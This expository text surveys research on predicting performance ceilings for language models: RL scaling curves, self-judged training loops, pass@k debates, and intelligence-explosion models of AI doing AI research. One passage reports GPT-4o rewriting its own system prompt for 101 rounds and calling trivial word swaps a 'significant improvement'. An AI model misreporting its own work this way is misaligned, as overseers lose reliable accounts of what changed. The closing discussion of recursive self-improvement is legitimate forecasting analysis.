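Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to predict a ceiling for a language model, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a program that checked the model's answers against the correct ones. Training therefore couldn't push the model towards wrong answers just because it had rated them correct, as might happen if it graded its own work.

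Their measure of progress is the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct, on problems kept out of training. They describe it with the equation

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ),

where C is the computation used so far, R is the pass rate at that point and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. This is the logistic curve again, with the logarithm of computation in place of time.

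The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). In the main test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, extended it to 100,000, and let the run continue. The later scores closely followed the prediction. They repeated the test on a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a 45,000 GPU-hour run, and the prediction held again.

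To see how much A varies by chance, they did a smaller training run three times. The fitted ceilings differed by at most 0.015 either way, so they adopted an error margin of 0.02. Part of this precision comes from averaging each score over 1,000 problems with 16 attempts at each, so chance variation in the attempts moves it by less than one percentage point. On the earlier example's 100-question test, chance could move a score by nine points.

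Both forecasts covered only the last tenth of a curve, so they were easier than the increases in computation suggest. For the 8-billion-parameter run, the fitted values are A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. According to the equation, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The predicted rise between the two was therefore at most about three percentage points, whatever the starting level. The Scout forecast was a harder test, since it began at 90% of the total gain and covered nearly a threefold increase in computation. Neither forecast contradicts the finding that data from before the bend are of little use for predicting the ceiling.

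### Three ceilings from one run

Even this late in the run, the choice of curve mattered a great deal. Researchers who study the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, usually fit a power law:

R = A − D/Cᴮ,

where D is a constant. Khatri and colleagues fitted both curves to the same 8-billion-parameter run.

| Data used in the fit | Ceiling from the sigmoid | Ceiling from the power law |
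|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 0.645 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 0.645 | 0.74 |

The run levelled off near 0.65. A forecaster who trusted the power law would have expected the model to solve every problem eventually, or about three quarters of them if the fit had left out a few more early points.

At high compute, when C is much larger than C_mid, the sigmoid is nearly the same as a power law with the same ceiling. At 50,000 GPU-hours, the sigmoid has reached 93.0% of its total gain and the matching power law 92.5%. But at C_mid, the sigmoid has reached half its gain and the power law none. According to the sigmoid fit, the model had made only 3% of its gain by 1,500 GPU-hours and 21% by 5,000, so both power-law fits included a long stretch where the power law has the wrong shape. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted entirely to data from late in the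 run, for example from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

At 50,000 GPU-hours, a forecaster could already have had some reason to prefer the sigmoid. When the fit started later, the power law's ceiling fell by 0.26 while the sigmoid's stayed the same, which suggests that the power law didn't match the data. Such instability is a good reason to reject a fit, but a wrong curve can also give a stable ceiling, so the sigmoid's stability didn't prove it was right.

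Two choices in the sigmoid fit could have influenced the result. Khatri and colleagues usually leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises quickly and doesn't follow the curve. This made no difference for this run, since a fit to all the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours also gives 0.645. They also searched for the ceiling A only between 0.45 and 0.80, so the sigmoid fit could not have matched the power law's ceiling of 1.0. These limits probably didn't produce the 0.645, which is well inside the range. They would matter more in a shorter run, where the data might be compatible with ceilings far above 0.80.

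A more important limitation is that the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the ceiling of 0.645 applies to problems of that kind. Scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, also rose steadily during the main runs. But in runs that used fewer attempts per training step, scores on outside tests stalled early while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising. A forecast that is correct for one measure can therefore be wrong for another measure of the same model.

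### The ceiling belongs to the recipe

The fitted ceiling changed when Khatri and colleagues changed the recipe. In this table, batch size is the amount of material the model processes before each adjustment, and answer length is measured in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

| Recipe | Fitted ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to half the gain (C_mid) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, batch size 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 |
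| Batch size 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Recipes with higher ceilings can look worse at first. By 5,000 GPU-hours, the standard recipe had made 79% of its fitted gain, and the recipe with the largest batches had made only 21%. A developer who kept whichever recipe was ahead at that point would have chosen the one with the lower ceiling.

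One of the largest changes in the fitted ceiling came from numerical precision. In these runs, some chips write the solutions and others update the model. The two groups use different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. The training method depends on the ratio between these probabilities, so small rounding errors can distort training. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, with the same model, problems and verifier. The lower ceiling was therefore a result of rounding errors rather than the limit of what an 8-billion-parameter model could learn from these problems.

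The recipe without the fix became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so 0.52 is the level projected from its curve, which the run might never have reached. The fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place. Its effect on the ceiling depended on the rest of the recipe, so we can't just add 0.09 to the forecast for another run.

Instability also limits these forecasts. Khatri and colleagues claim accurate predictions only for stable recipes, and they chose their final recipe partly because its runs were stable. Another recipe they tested, modelled on the one used by the Chinese company DeepSeek, broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours. The pass-rate curve alone may give little warning of a breakdown. The share of solutions cut off at the length limit was a better signal. When it reached 10–15%, training usually broke down and didn't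 recover without intervention.

### Two curves that fit equally well

A year later, a smaller study found that the sigmoid isn't always the better choice. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, in two separate runs. One used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 programming problems. They fitted the sigmoid to the scores from the first 200 training steps. They also fitted a log-linear curve,

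R = R₀ + b × ln(C/C_ref),

where b and C_ref are constants. This is logarithmic growth, so it has no ceiling. They then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the total computation.

Up to step 200, the two curves fit the data almost equally well. Their R² values, which give the share of the variation in the scores that each curve accounts for, never differed by more than 0.04 across five tests and two runs. The log-linear curve had the higher value in three of the ten cases.

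The sigmoid and the log-linear curve made very different long-run predictions. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained on mathematics and programming scored 46.2% at step 200. The sigmoid put its ceiling at 46.6%, which left almost no room for improvement. The log-linear curve would pass 100% at about 1.3 million GPU-hours. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the curve must fail before then, but the data ended after only a few thousand GPU-hours and didn't show where.

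After step 200, the run that included programming problems levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted most of its scores better than the log-linear curve did. The run with mathematics alone followed the log-linear curve more closely. How well each curve fit the earlier scores didn't show which would better predict the later ones.

The mathematics run also shows the risk of using a fitted curve to judge how complete that curve is. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 14.3% before training to 33.1% at step 200, and the sigmoid put the ceiling at 36.1%. By that estimate, the model had made 86% of its total gain, close to the 90% at which the successful Scout forecast began. But the run then followed the curve without a ceiling. Modis's accuracy estimates have the same weakness.

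Some of the fitted ceilings were clearly unreliable. For the mathematics run, the sigmoid gave a ceiling of 100% on two of the five tests, because that was the highest value the researchers allowed. For the run that included programming, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was 48.5% when the researchers measured computation in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. The model had already scored 36.7%, so the predicted room for improvement was either about 12 percentage points or about one. The two measures of computation are closely related, and choosing between them doesn't affect what the model can learn.

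Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for why both curves fit so well. In their simplified model of training, the system picks a strategy for solving a problem and then carries it out, and training gradually makes valid strategies more likely. They prove that both curves approximate the resulting progress over a limited range. The largest error shrinks with the square of the range's width, so either curve will fit closely over a short enough range. Even in this model, where the true limit is well defined, the fitted A need not equal it. They conclude that their fitted ceilings don't establish how well the AI model would do in the long run.

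This doesn't overturn the result for the longer runs. Khatri and colleagues had much more data from late in training and tested on the same kind of problem they trained on, whereas Cheng and colleagues used separate tests, some in subjects outside the training. Their forecasts were most reliable in mathematics and less so in programming and planning. But their results show that a close fit over the first half of a run isn't enough to justify predicting a ceiling.

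### Waiting for the curve to flatten

One response is to name no ceiling until the data show one. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, applied a rule of this kind to a different sort of curve, which plots models' scores on a task against a separate measure of their ability. They wanted to know whether more capable models can communicate any concept to each other, or whether some concepts stay hard to communicate however capable the models become. In the task, one model labels a set of texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Another sees only the texts and the labels, and writes a description of the concept. The score depends on how well labels based on this description match the original ones. They tested 1,270 concepts on 14 models.

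For each concept, they fitted a straight line and a logistic curve. They accepted the logistic curve only if it did better on a statistical criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Otherwise they classed the concept as still rising and gave no ceiling. If they accepted the logistic curve, they calculated a 95% confidence interval for its ceiling. They called a concept "bounded" only if the top of that interval was below a threshold, which they set by testing the best models on simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

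Under this rule, 884 of the 1,270 concepts were still rising and 321 had levelled off without falling clearly short of the threshold. Only 65 were bounded. Many of these depended on social identity or on knowledge of a particular group, such as a community's in-jokes. Spangher and colleagues then tried GPT-5.6, a model far more capable than any of the 14, and all 65 concepts stayed below the threshold. The rule passed this test, although the scores could still have been rising slowly.

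The classifications were less reliable where the flattening depended on a single model. When the researchers refitted the curves without the most capable model, 36% of the concepts that had levelled off at or near the threshold changed category, mostly back to "still rising". Of the bounded concepts, 23% changed category, compared with 3% of those still rising. A curve can look flat because its last point happens to be low, so waiting for several flat points is safer than relying on one.

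The number of bounded concepts also depended on the scale used for ability, as the Qwen result depended on the measure of computation. The number fell from 65 to 12 with another index built from the same ability tests, which ranks the models in almost the same order but puts the strongest ones closer together. It rose to 273 with evenly spaced ranks. How flat a curve looks depends on how far apart its last few points are, and ability has no natural unit that would determine that spacing.

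The rule also does not give the best short-term forecasts. When the researchers predicted the most capable model's score from the other models, the typical error was 0.062 using the rule, 0.075 always using a straight line, and 0.051 always using a logistic curve. Someone who only needs to predict the next point may do better to assume that progress will slow down, even when the evidence for a ceiling is too weak to state one.

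An even simpler check is to compare the predicted ceiling with the level already reached, because an automatic fit can produce a ceiling that is lower. This happened when the same researchers estimated how much a model could gain from better instructions. For one set of AIME problems, the fitted ceiling was 0.480, although the search for better instructions had already reached 0.533. They replaced the fitted ceiling with a constrained estimate of 0.633.

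### What the successful forecasts share

In all the successful predictions, most of the problem stayed fixed. Khatri and colleagues didn't change the model, the problems or the training method during a run, and they used a method that remained stable. Jones varied the board, but in equal steps that changed the results in a regular way. Both also used measures with a known maximum and little noise. These conditions would not have been enough if the data had stopped too soon. The language-model forecasts relied on data from well past the middle of the curve, and Jones relied on a perfect player that supplied the ceiling.

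Before a run ends, a forecaster can partly check its predicted ceiling by trying several types of curve, repeating the fit without the early points, and measuring progress on another reasonable scale. If the ceiling moves by much more than the difference between repeated runs, she should report the whole range. For the 8-billion-parameter run at 50,000 GPU-hours, the two types of curve would have given a range of 0.645 to 1.0. To report only 0.645, she would have needed a reason to reject the power law, such as its sensitivity to the starting point or experience with similar runs.

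These checks apply to a fixed recipe, but most of the large jumps in level came from changes to the recipe. Jones's method can help when the change is one of degree, such as a larger board or network, because a forecaster can try several small versions and extend the pattern. It would not have helped with the rounding error. Fixing that error did not extend anything the earlier runs had varied, so a forecaster could not have predicted 0.61 from smaller runs without the fix.

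## What stops a model that trains on its own output?

In the training runs described so far, a program checked the language model's answers against the correct ones. Many tasks have no such program, so developers sometimes use the model to grade its own answers. The ceiling then depends on how many of its mistakes the model can detect.

### One round of self-judged training

Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 50 are correct. It then judges each answer, accepting 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. That leaves 40 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so 67% of the accepted answers are correct. If training on these works perfectly, the next version will be right 67% of the time. The entire 17-point gain comes from the judging. If the model had accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate of 60%, half of the accepted answers would still have been correct, and the training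 would have gained nothing.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the answers a model accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers. If training reproduces the accepted answers faithfully, each round raises the model's accuracy by the size of the gap.

To improve by training on its own answers, a model only has to accept correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. The common claim that it must be better at judging than at answering is a little misleading. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct, and the model accepts 81 of those and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 86% of the time, less often than its answers. But 94% of the accepted answers are correct, so training on them can still raise its accuracy by four points.

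The gain from the first round doesn't show how high accuracy can go. In the first example, the judging doubled the odds of a correct answer from 1:1 to 2:1, which raised accuracy from 50% to 67%. If the misjudgments are random, a wrong answer accepted in one round may be rejected in the next. Each further round then doubles the odds again, and accuracy rises to 80%, then 89%, and approaches a ceiling of 100%. But if the model always gives the same verdict on the same answer, then after one round it writes only answers that it already accepts. Judging them again removes nothing, so the ceiling is 67%.

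Song and colleagues ran a loop of this kind on Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast in the large models as in the small ones. This looks more like the case of fixed verdicts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models settled on wrong answers that they couldn't recognise as wrong.

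How the model judges answers also matters. The loop lasted two or three rounds when the model wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, but the gap closed after one round when the 7-billion-parameter model only labelled answers correct or incorrect. Combining judging methods can help. For the largest Qwen-2 model, accepting only answers that passed all three methods raised the gap to 3.7 points, from 2.5 with the best single method.

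Scores can overstate how much the judging has improved a model. In the first round, the two smaller models' accuracy rose by more than the gap because training also taught them the answer format the test required, which is a one-time gain.

On some tasks, a model gains almost nothing from judging its own answers. Qwen-2's largest model answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and judging its answers raised that by less than one percentage point. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. The Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters also gained almost nothing on 4×4 Sudoku, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. The 72-billion-parameter model solved only 9% of the puzzles, but about 26% of the solutions it accepted were correct. A forecaster who had tested only the three smaller models would have concluded that self-judged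 training doesn't work on Sudoku.

### A formula for the limit

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn the closing gap into a formula for the ceiling. They measure progress by uncertainty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer. An answer that the model is sure to give has an uncertainty of 0, and less likely answers have higher values. U_s is the average uncertainty of the model's ordinary answers, and U_v is the average for the answers it selects by judging. Two equations describe how these change during training:

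dU_s/dt = −α × E

dU_v/dt = −β × E

Here t is time in epochs (passes through the training problems), and α and β are constants. E is the force that drives improvement, and it depends on the gap between the two uncertainties:

E = k × (U_s − U_v) − b

Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so answering improves faster than judging. This shrinks the gap between them, which slows improvement. Each uncertainty's distance from its limit then falls by the same factor, e^(−k(α−β)), in every epoch. This is the pattern of shrinking gains that made a ceiling easiest to estimate from test scores.

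The final uncertainty of the model's answers is

U_s(final) = U_s(start) − α/(α − β) × (G − b/k),

where G is the starting gap and b/k is the gap that remains when improvement stops. If b is 0, the gap closes completely.

Suppose uncertainty starts at 1.0 for answering and 0.8 for judging, with b = 0 and α = 1. If β is 0.5, answering improves twice as fast as judging, so its uncertainty falls by 0.4 while that of judging falls by 0.2, and the two meet at 0.6. They meet at 0.33 if β is 0.7, and at 0 if β is 0.8. The table shows the uncertainty of the answers in these three cases, with k = 1.

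| Epoch | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0 |

After one epoch, the three curves are almost the same. A forecaster can do better by also measuring the judging, because β/α is the fall in U_v divided by the fall in U_s, but the measurement has to be very precise. If β is really 0.7, U_v is 0.679 after one epoch. A measurement of 0.662, only 2.5% too low, would put β at 0.8 and move the predicted limit from 0.33 to about 0. At β = 0.9, the formula gives −1, which is impossible. The formula divides by α − β, so it becomes unstable when judging improves nearly as fast as answering, just as the earlier estimates did when q was close to 1.

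The formula also implies that if two models start out equally good at judging, the one with worse initial answers finishes with better ones, because the larger gap drives more improvement. For example, if judging starts at 0.8 and β is 0.5, a model whose answers start at 1.0 ends at 0.6, while one whose answers start at 1.1 ends at 0.5. This is hard to believe as a general rule. It probably means that α and β differ between models, so a forecaster has to estimate them again for each.

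Sun and colleagues' own results support this. They compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter model at different stages of development, and the fitted α was 146 for the least trained version and 16 for the most trained.

Sun and colleagues ran their main experiments on three small Phi models and Llama-3.2-3B, using two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. They ran further tests on logic and programming. Each model trained for ten epochs. For Phi-4-mini on the two mathematics sets, the exponential curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. But they fitted these curves to all ten epochs, so the results show that the equations can describe a finished run. They suggest using the first few epochs to decide how long to train. That would require forecasting the rest of the run, and a good fit to the whole run doesn't measure how accurate the forecast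 would be.

Even an accurate forecast of a model's uncertainty may be a poor guide to its accuracy, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer has an uncertainty of 0. In most of Sun and colleagues' runs, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell, with correlations mostly between −0.85 and −0.99. For Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, however, the correlation was about +0.17. With one method of judging, its accuracy began to fall along with its uncertainty after several epochs, perhaps because the model was learning from confident mistakes. The selection method makes such learning more likely because it discards answers with low marks and then picks the remaining answer with the lowest uncertainty for its length. Part of the measured gap therefore reflects a preference for answers the model was already likely to give.

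### Does the base model set the ceiling?

Judging can only select from the answers a model produces. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this limits reinforcement learning even when an outside program checks the answers. In their view, current training makes a model find its good answers more reliably but doesn't give it new ones. If so, the base model, the version before this training, already sets the ceiling.

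They test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 5%. Its average single-attempt score, pass@1, is 17.5%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B, so pass@1 rises to 45%. But the training has also reduced the number of problems the model can solve. With 128 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

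Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several model families, on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 GSM8K problems it solved least often, and for 24 of those problems they found at least one correct solution with valid reasoning.

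If Yue and colleagues are right, a forecaster could estimate the ceiling before training begins by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. They use its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts, as a stand-in for the ceiling. But the choice of 256 is arbitrary, since more attempts will usually solve more problems. As they acknowledge, even random text would contain a correct solution after enough attempts.

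*ProRL*, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, argues, on the contrary, that with long enough training, reinforcement learning can reach solutions that the base model doesn't find no matter how many attempts it gets.

Later work supports a limited version of this claim. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with an outside checker (RLVR) and tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable during training, while the model increasingly lost the ability to solve other problems. A falling pass@256 can therefore hide real gains. Some of the new successes could be luck. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 23% chance of solving the problem in the next 256 without any training. Luck is a less likely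 explanation for a second result, in which training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), the chance of solving a problem falls exponentially with the number of steps, and training helps by making existing skills more reliable. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will succeed about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises that 80% to 95%, it will succeed about once in 13. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

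This would reconcile the newly solved problems with evidence that training leaves much of a model's inner workings unchanged. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that such training changes which answers a model gives without reshaping its internal representations of errors in arithmetic. A forecaster needs to know which problems a model can solve, and the base model's pass@256 is only a rough guide. It will be too low if training makes long solutions more reliable, and too high if the trained model can no longer solve problems that the base model sometimes could.

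### What outside information adds

To find out directly how much self-judgment limits a model, researchers can train it again with correct judgments. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is who from what they say. The models trained on puzzles with two or three people and were then tested on puzzles with two to eight.

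Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved 31.0% of the puzzles before training. One round of self-judged training raised this to 40.7%, and a second to 43.3%. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, the ceiling would be about 44.3%. The third round reached 44.1% at best, and 42.5% when the model's verdicts had to meet the same confidence threshold as in the earlier rounds. The most successful self-judged method, which moved from easy puzzles to hard ones, reached 44.8%. This simple extrapolation therefore gave a good estimate for this recipe, although errors of one to three points in each score mean that some of its accuracy was luck.

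A round of true feedback after the first self-judged round then took the model well past that ceiling, to 53.2%. The self-judged round helped, since one round of true feedback without it reached only 46.6%. Qi and colleagues report a best result of 53.3% for this model with true feedback, so self-judgment alone had achieved roughly three fifths of the possible gain.

The difference almost disappeared in a larger model. Gemma 3 12B reached 52.8% when it criticised and revised its own answers over several turns, compared with 53.6% with true feedback. One self-judged round raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score only from 7.8% to 8.4%. As in the Sudoku experiment, results from small models would have been a poor guide to what a larger one could do.

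A stronger model can also supply the outside information, but only if its output contains something the weaker model lacks. Sun and colleagues gave their models a limited number of solutions written by DeepSeek-V3. On MATH, where DeepSeek-V3 was well ahead, this raised final accuracy by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with self-judged training alone. On GSM8K, where DeepSeek-V3 was only slightly ahead, the changes were +0.1 and −0.8 points, respectively.

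Sometimes a model's output can be checked without relying on the model's own judgment. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, a system for solving ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another and must infer the rule. SOAR writes a candidate rule as a computer program and runs it on the examples. For each puzzle it writes 3,000 programs, then makes 3,000 attempts to repair the promising ones. This search raised the models' success rate from 1–2% to 14–26%, but further attempts with the same model brought smaller and smaller gains.

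SOAR then trains the model on the programs from the search and searches again with the improved model. It can learn even from failures, because a program that gives the wrong output for one puzzle correctly solves a different puzzle whose answer is that output. After four rounds of training, it solved an additional 10–19% of the puzzles, depending on the size of the model, and the best version solved 52% of the public test set. Each search levelled off, but training raised the level at which the next search would level off. A forecaster who fitted a curve to a single search would have found the ceiling of a fixed model and missed the gains from retraining it.

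SOAR's gains came partly from information outside the model. A computer ran every program, and the training also used the true answers to 400 practice puzzles. When the system trained on the test puzzles without their answers, it solved only another 3–5%.

Loops with a reliable checker can still level off. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, offer an explanation based on the amount of training data. A better model writes more answers that pass the check, so the next round has more data and can produce a better model still. If we leave out a small correction, their guarantee for the next round is

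next score ≥ 1 − γ − κ/√(current score),

where γ is the share of questions that may be unusually hard for the model, and κ gets smaller as the number of questions per round grows. With γ = 0.05 and κ = 0.2, a model that starts at 30% has a guaranteed score of 58% after one round, then 69%, then 71%, where it stays. A model that starts at 4% has no guarantee of improving, because too few of its answers pass the check. With four times as many questions, κ halves. The guaranteed score then levels off at 84%, and even the model that starts at 4% can get there.

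These figures are limits on what Liu and colleagues can prove, and the actual score may be higher. But the theory suggests why a loop may fail for a weak model and work for a slightly stronger one, and why a flat curve may rise again if the developer supplies more questions.

### Change without improvement

A loop can also keep running after it stops improving anything. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The models' parameters stayed fixed. In each round, a model drafted new instructions, tried them in test conversations, and then either adopted them or ended the run by declaring that no further change was worthwhile. The goal was improvement in some runs and a happier model in others, and some runs had no goal.

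Of the 54 runs, 31 ended with such a declaration. Two Claude models stopped in all of their runs, usually within three rounds, but GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue past the usual limit of 20 rounds, and it was still going after 101. Its instructions stayed at about 200 to 300 words, but roughly 30% of the distinct words were new each round. In one round, the model replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering", and described the result as a significant improvement.

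Stroganov then tested whether the changes in the improvement runs had made any difference. He took questions that the models had used in their own tests, generated answers under the old and new instructions, and had the same model pick the better answer without knowing which instructions had produced it. He counted a preference only if it held when he swapped the order of the answers. For GPT-4o, none of the 20 comparisons produced a stable preference. For GPT-5.1, the old instructions won eight comparisons and the new ones three, with seven undecided. Claude Opus 4.5 did better: the new instructions won seven and the old ones won one. But most of the wins for the two Claude models came from the first change, and their few later changes were as likely to make the answers worse as better.

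A different judge might have seen differences that GPT-4o missed, but the loop relied on GPT-4o's own judgment, so it couldn't select among changes that GPT-4o couldn't tell apart. A model's decision to stop isn't good evidence of a ceiling either, because it also depends on the model's own judgment. The Claude models may have stopped at the right time, or they may have missed available improvements.

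### Signs that appear before the score flattens

The gap in accuracy between accepted answers and all answers gives about one round of warning that improvement will stop. In the example with fixed verdicts, the gap is already zero right after accuracy has risen by 17 points. To measure the gap, a developer needs many questions with known answers that were kept out of training. If the model accepts 600 of 1,000 answers and about half are correct, chance can move the measured gap by about 2.5 points in either direction. With 10,000 answers, this margin falls to 0.8 points.

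The share of answers that the model rejects is easier to measure, because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The gap can't be larger than this share, so a model that accepts 96% of its answers can gain at most four points from the next round of selection, however good its judgment is. In Stroganov's study, GPT-4o rejected fewer than 4% of its drafts, and Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72%. A high rejection rate doesn't guarantee a gain, since the model may be rejecting correct answers.

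Pass@k with a large k can fall while the ordinary score is still rising. Song and colleagues saw this in their self-judged loops, and Sun and colleagues saw it to a slight degree in theirs. When this happens, the model is losing rare correct answers that later rounds could have learned from. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends counting the problems that the base model could solve and the trained model can't. A total can hide these losses if the model becomes able to solve other problems at the same time. In the paper's experiments, which covered one model family and two mathematics tests, a method designed to prevent these losses got most of its advantage from doing so.

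If several of these signs appear, a trial round with true feedback can help find the cause. If Qi and colleagues had looked only at the self-judged scores, they might have concluded that a 4-billion-parameter model could solve no more than about 45% of the puzzles. With true feedback, the same model could reach at least 53%, so its own judging had set the lower limit. If true feedback doesn't help, the limit may lie in the model's size, the training problems or the training method, and better judging alone is unlikely to remove it.

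## What limits AI systems that do AI research?

AI systems that do AI research could build a better verifier, train a larger network, or replace any other part of the training recipe, which a model that trains on its own answers can't do. The ceiling of one recipe therefore might not limit them for long.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reasoned that if people can build a system slightly more intelligent than themselves, that system can build one slightly more intelligent than itself, and so on, until the latest system is as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. This works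 only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers accepted that diminishing returns could stop the process, as could a limit on how intelligent any system can be.

### Returns to research

Diminishing returns can slow the process without giving it a ceiling. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given amount of computation can do. The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling total research makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, total research has to quadruple before efficiency doubles. In general, efficiency doubles each time total research grows by a factor of 2^(1/r).

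Suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Every time software becomes twice as efficient, the chips do twice as much research per day. The next doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but the research goes twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. This ratio is about 0.89 if r is 1.2, and about 1.19 if r is 0.8. The table shows the total time needed for three gains in efficiency if the first doubling takes a year.

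| Gain in efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold (10 doublings) | 25 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |
| Millionfold (20 doublings) | 164 years | 20 years | 8.3 years |
| Billionfold (30 doublings) | 951 years | 30 years | 8.9 years |

With r at 0.8, growth keeps slowing, but efficiency eventually passes any level. With r at 1.2, the waiting times add up to about 9.2 years, so the equation has a vertical asymptote, like von Foerster's population curve, and something outside the equation has to stop the growth before that date. Neither case has a horizontal asymptote. Even with a perfect early measurement of r, a forecaster would learn only how fast the process is going and whether it is speeding up.

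A ceiling on efficiency would make r fall to zero as the process approached it. The early value of r doesn't show when that fall will begin, for the same reason that an S-curve's early growth doesn't show its damping function.

### A ceiling put in by assumption

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Houlden simulated what might happen after AI systems take over all the research at an AI company. In their scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each system thinks 30 times as fast as a person, and the number of chips stays fixed. They ran the simulation many times, drawing the unknown quantities at random from wide ranges. The range for r was 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

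Growth accelerates less in their model than in the table, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and experiments need computation as well as thought. The median assumption is that doubling AI labour speeds up research by only 23%. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency then takes about 97% as long as the last, instead of 89%.

Davidson and Houlden modeled a ceiling by making r fall by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero, where software can't improve any further. They placed this limit 6 to 16 factors of ten above the software of the first fully automated research systems, and treated all distances in that range as equally likely. They measured the distance in training efficiency, which is how little computation it takes to train a system to a given level. Computation and software together have recently added about one factor of ten a year,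 so the range corresponds to 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

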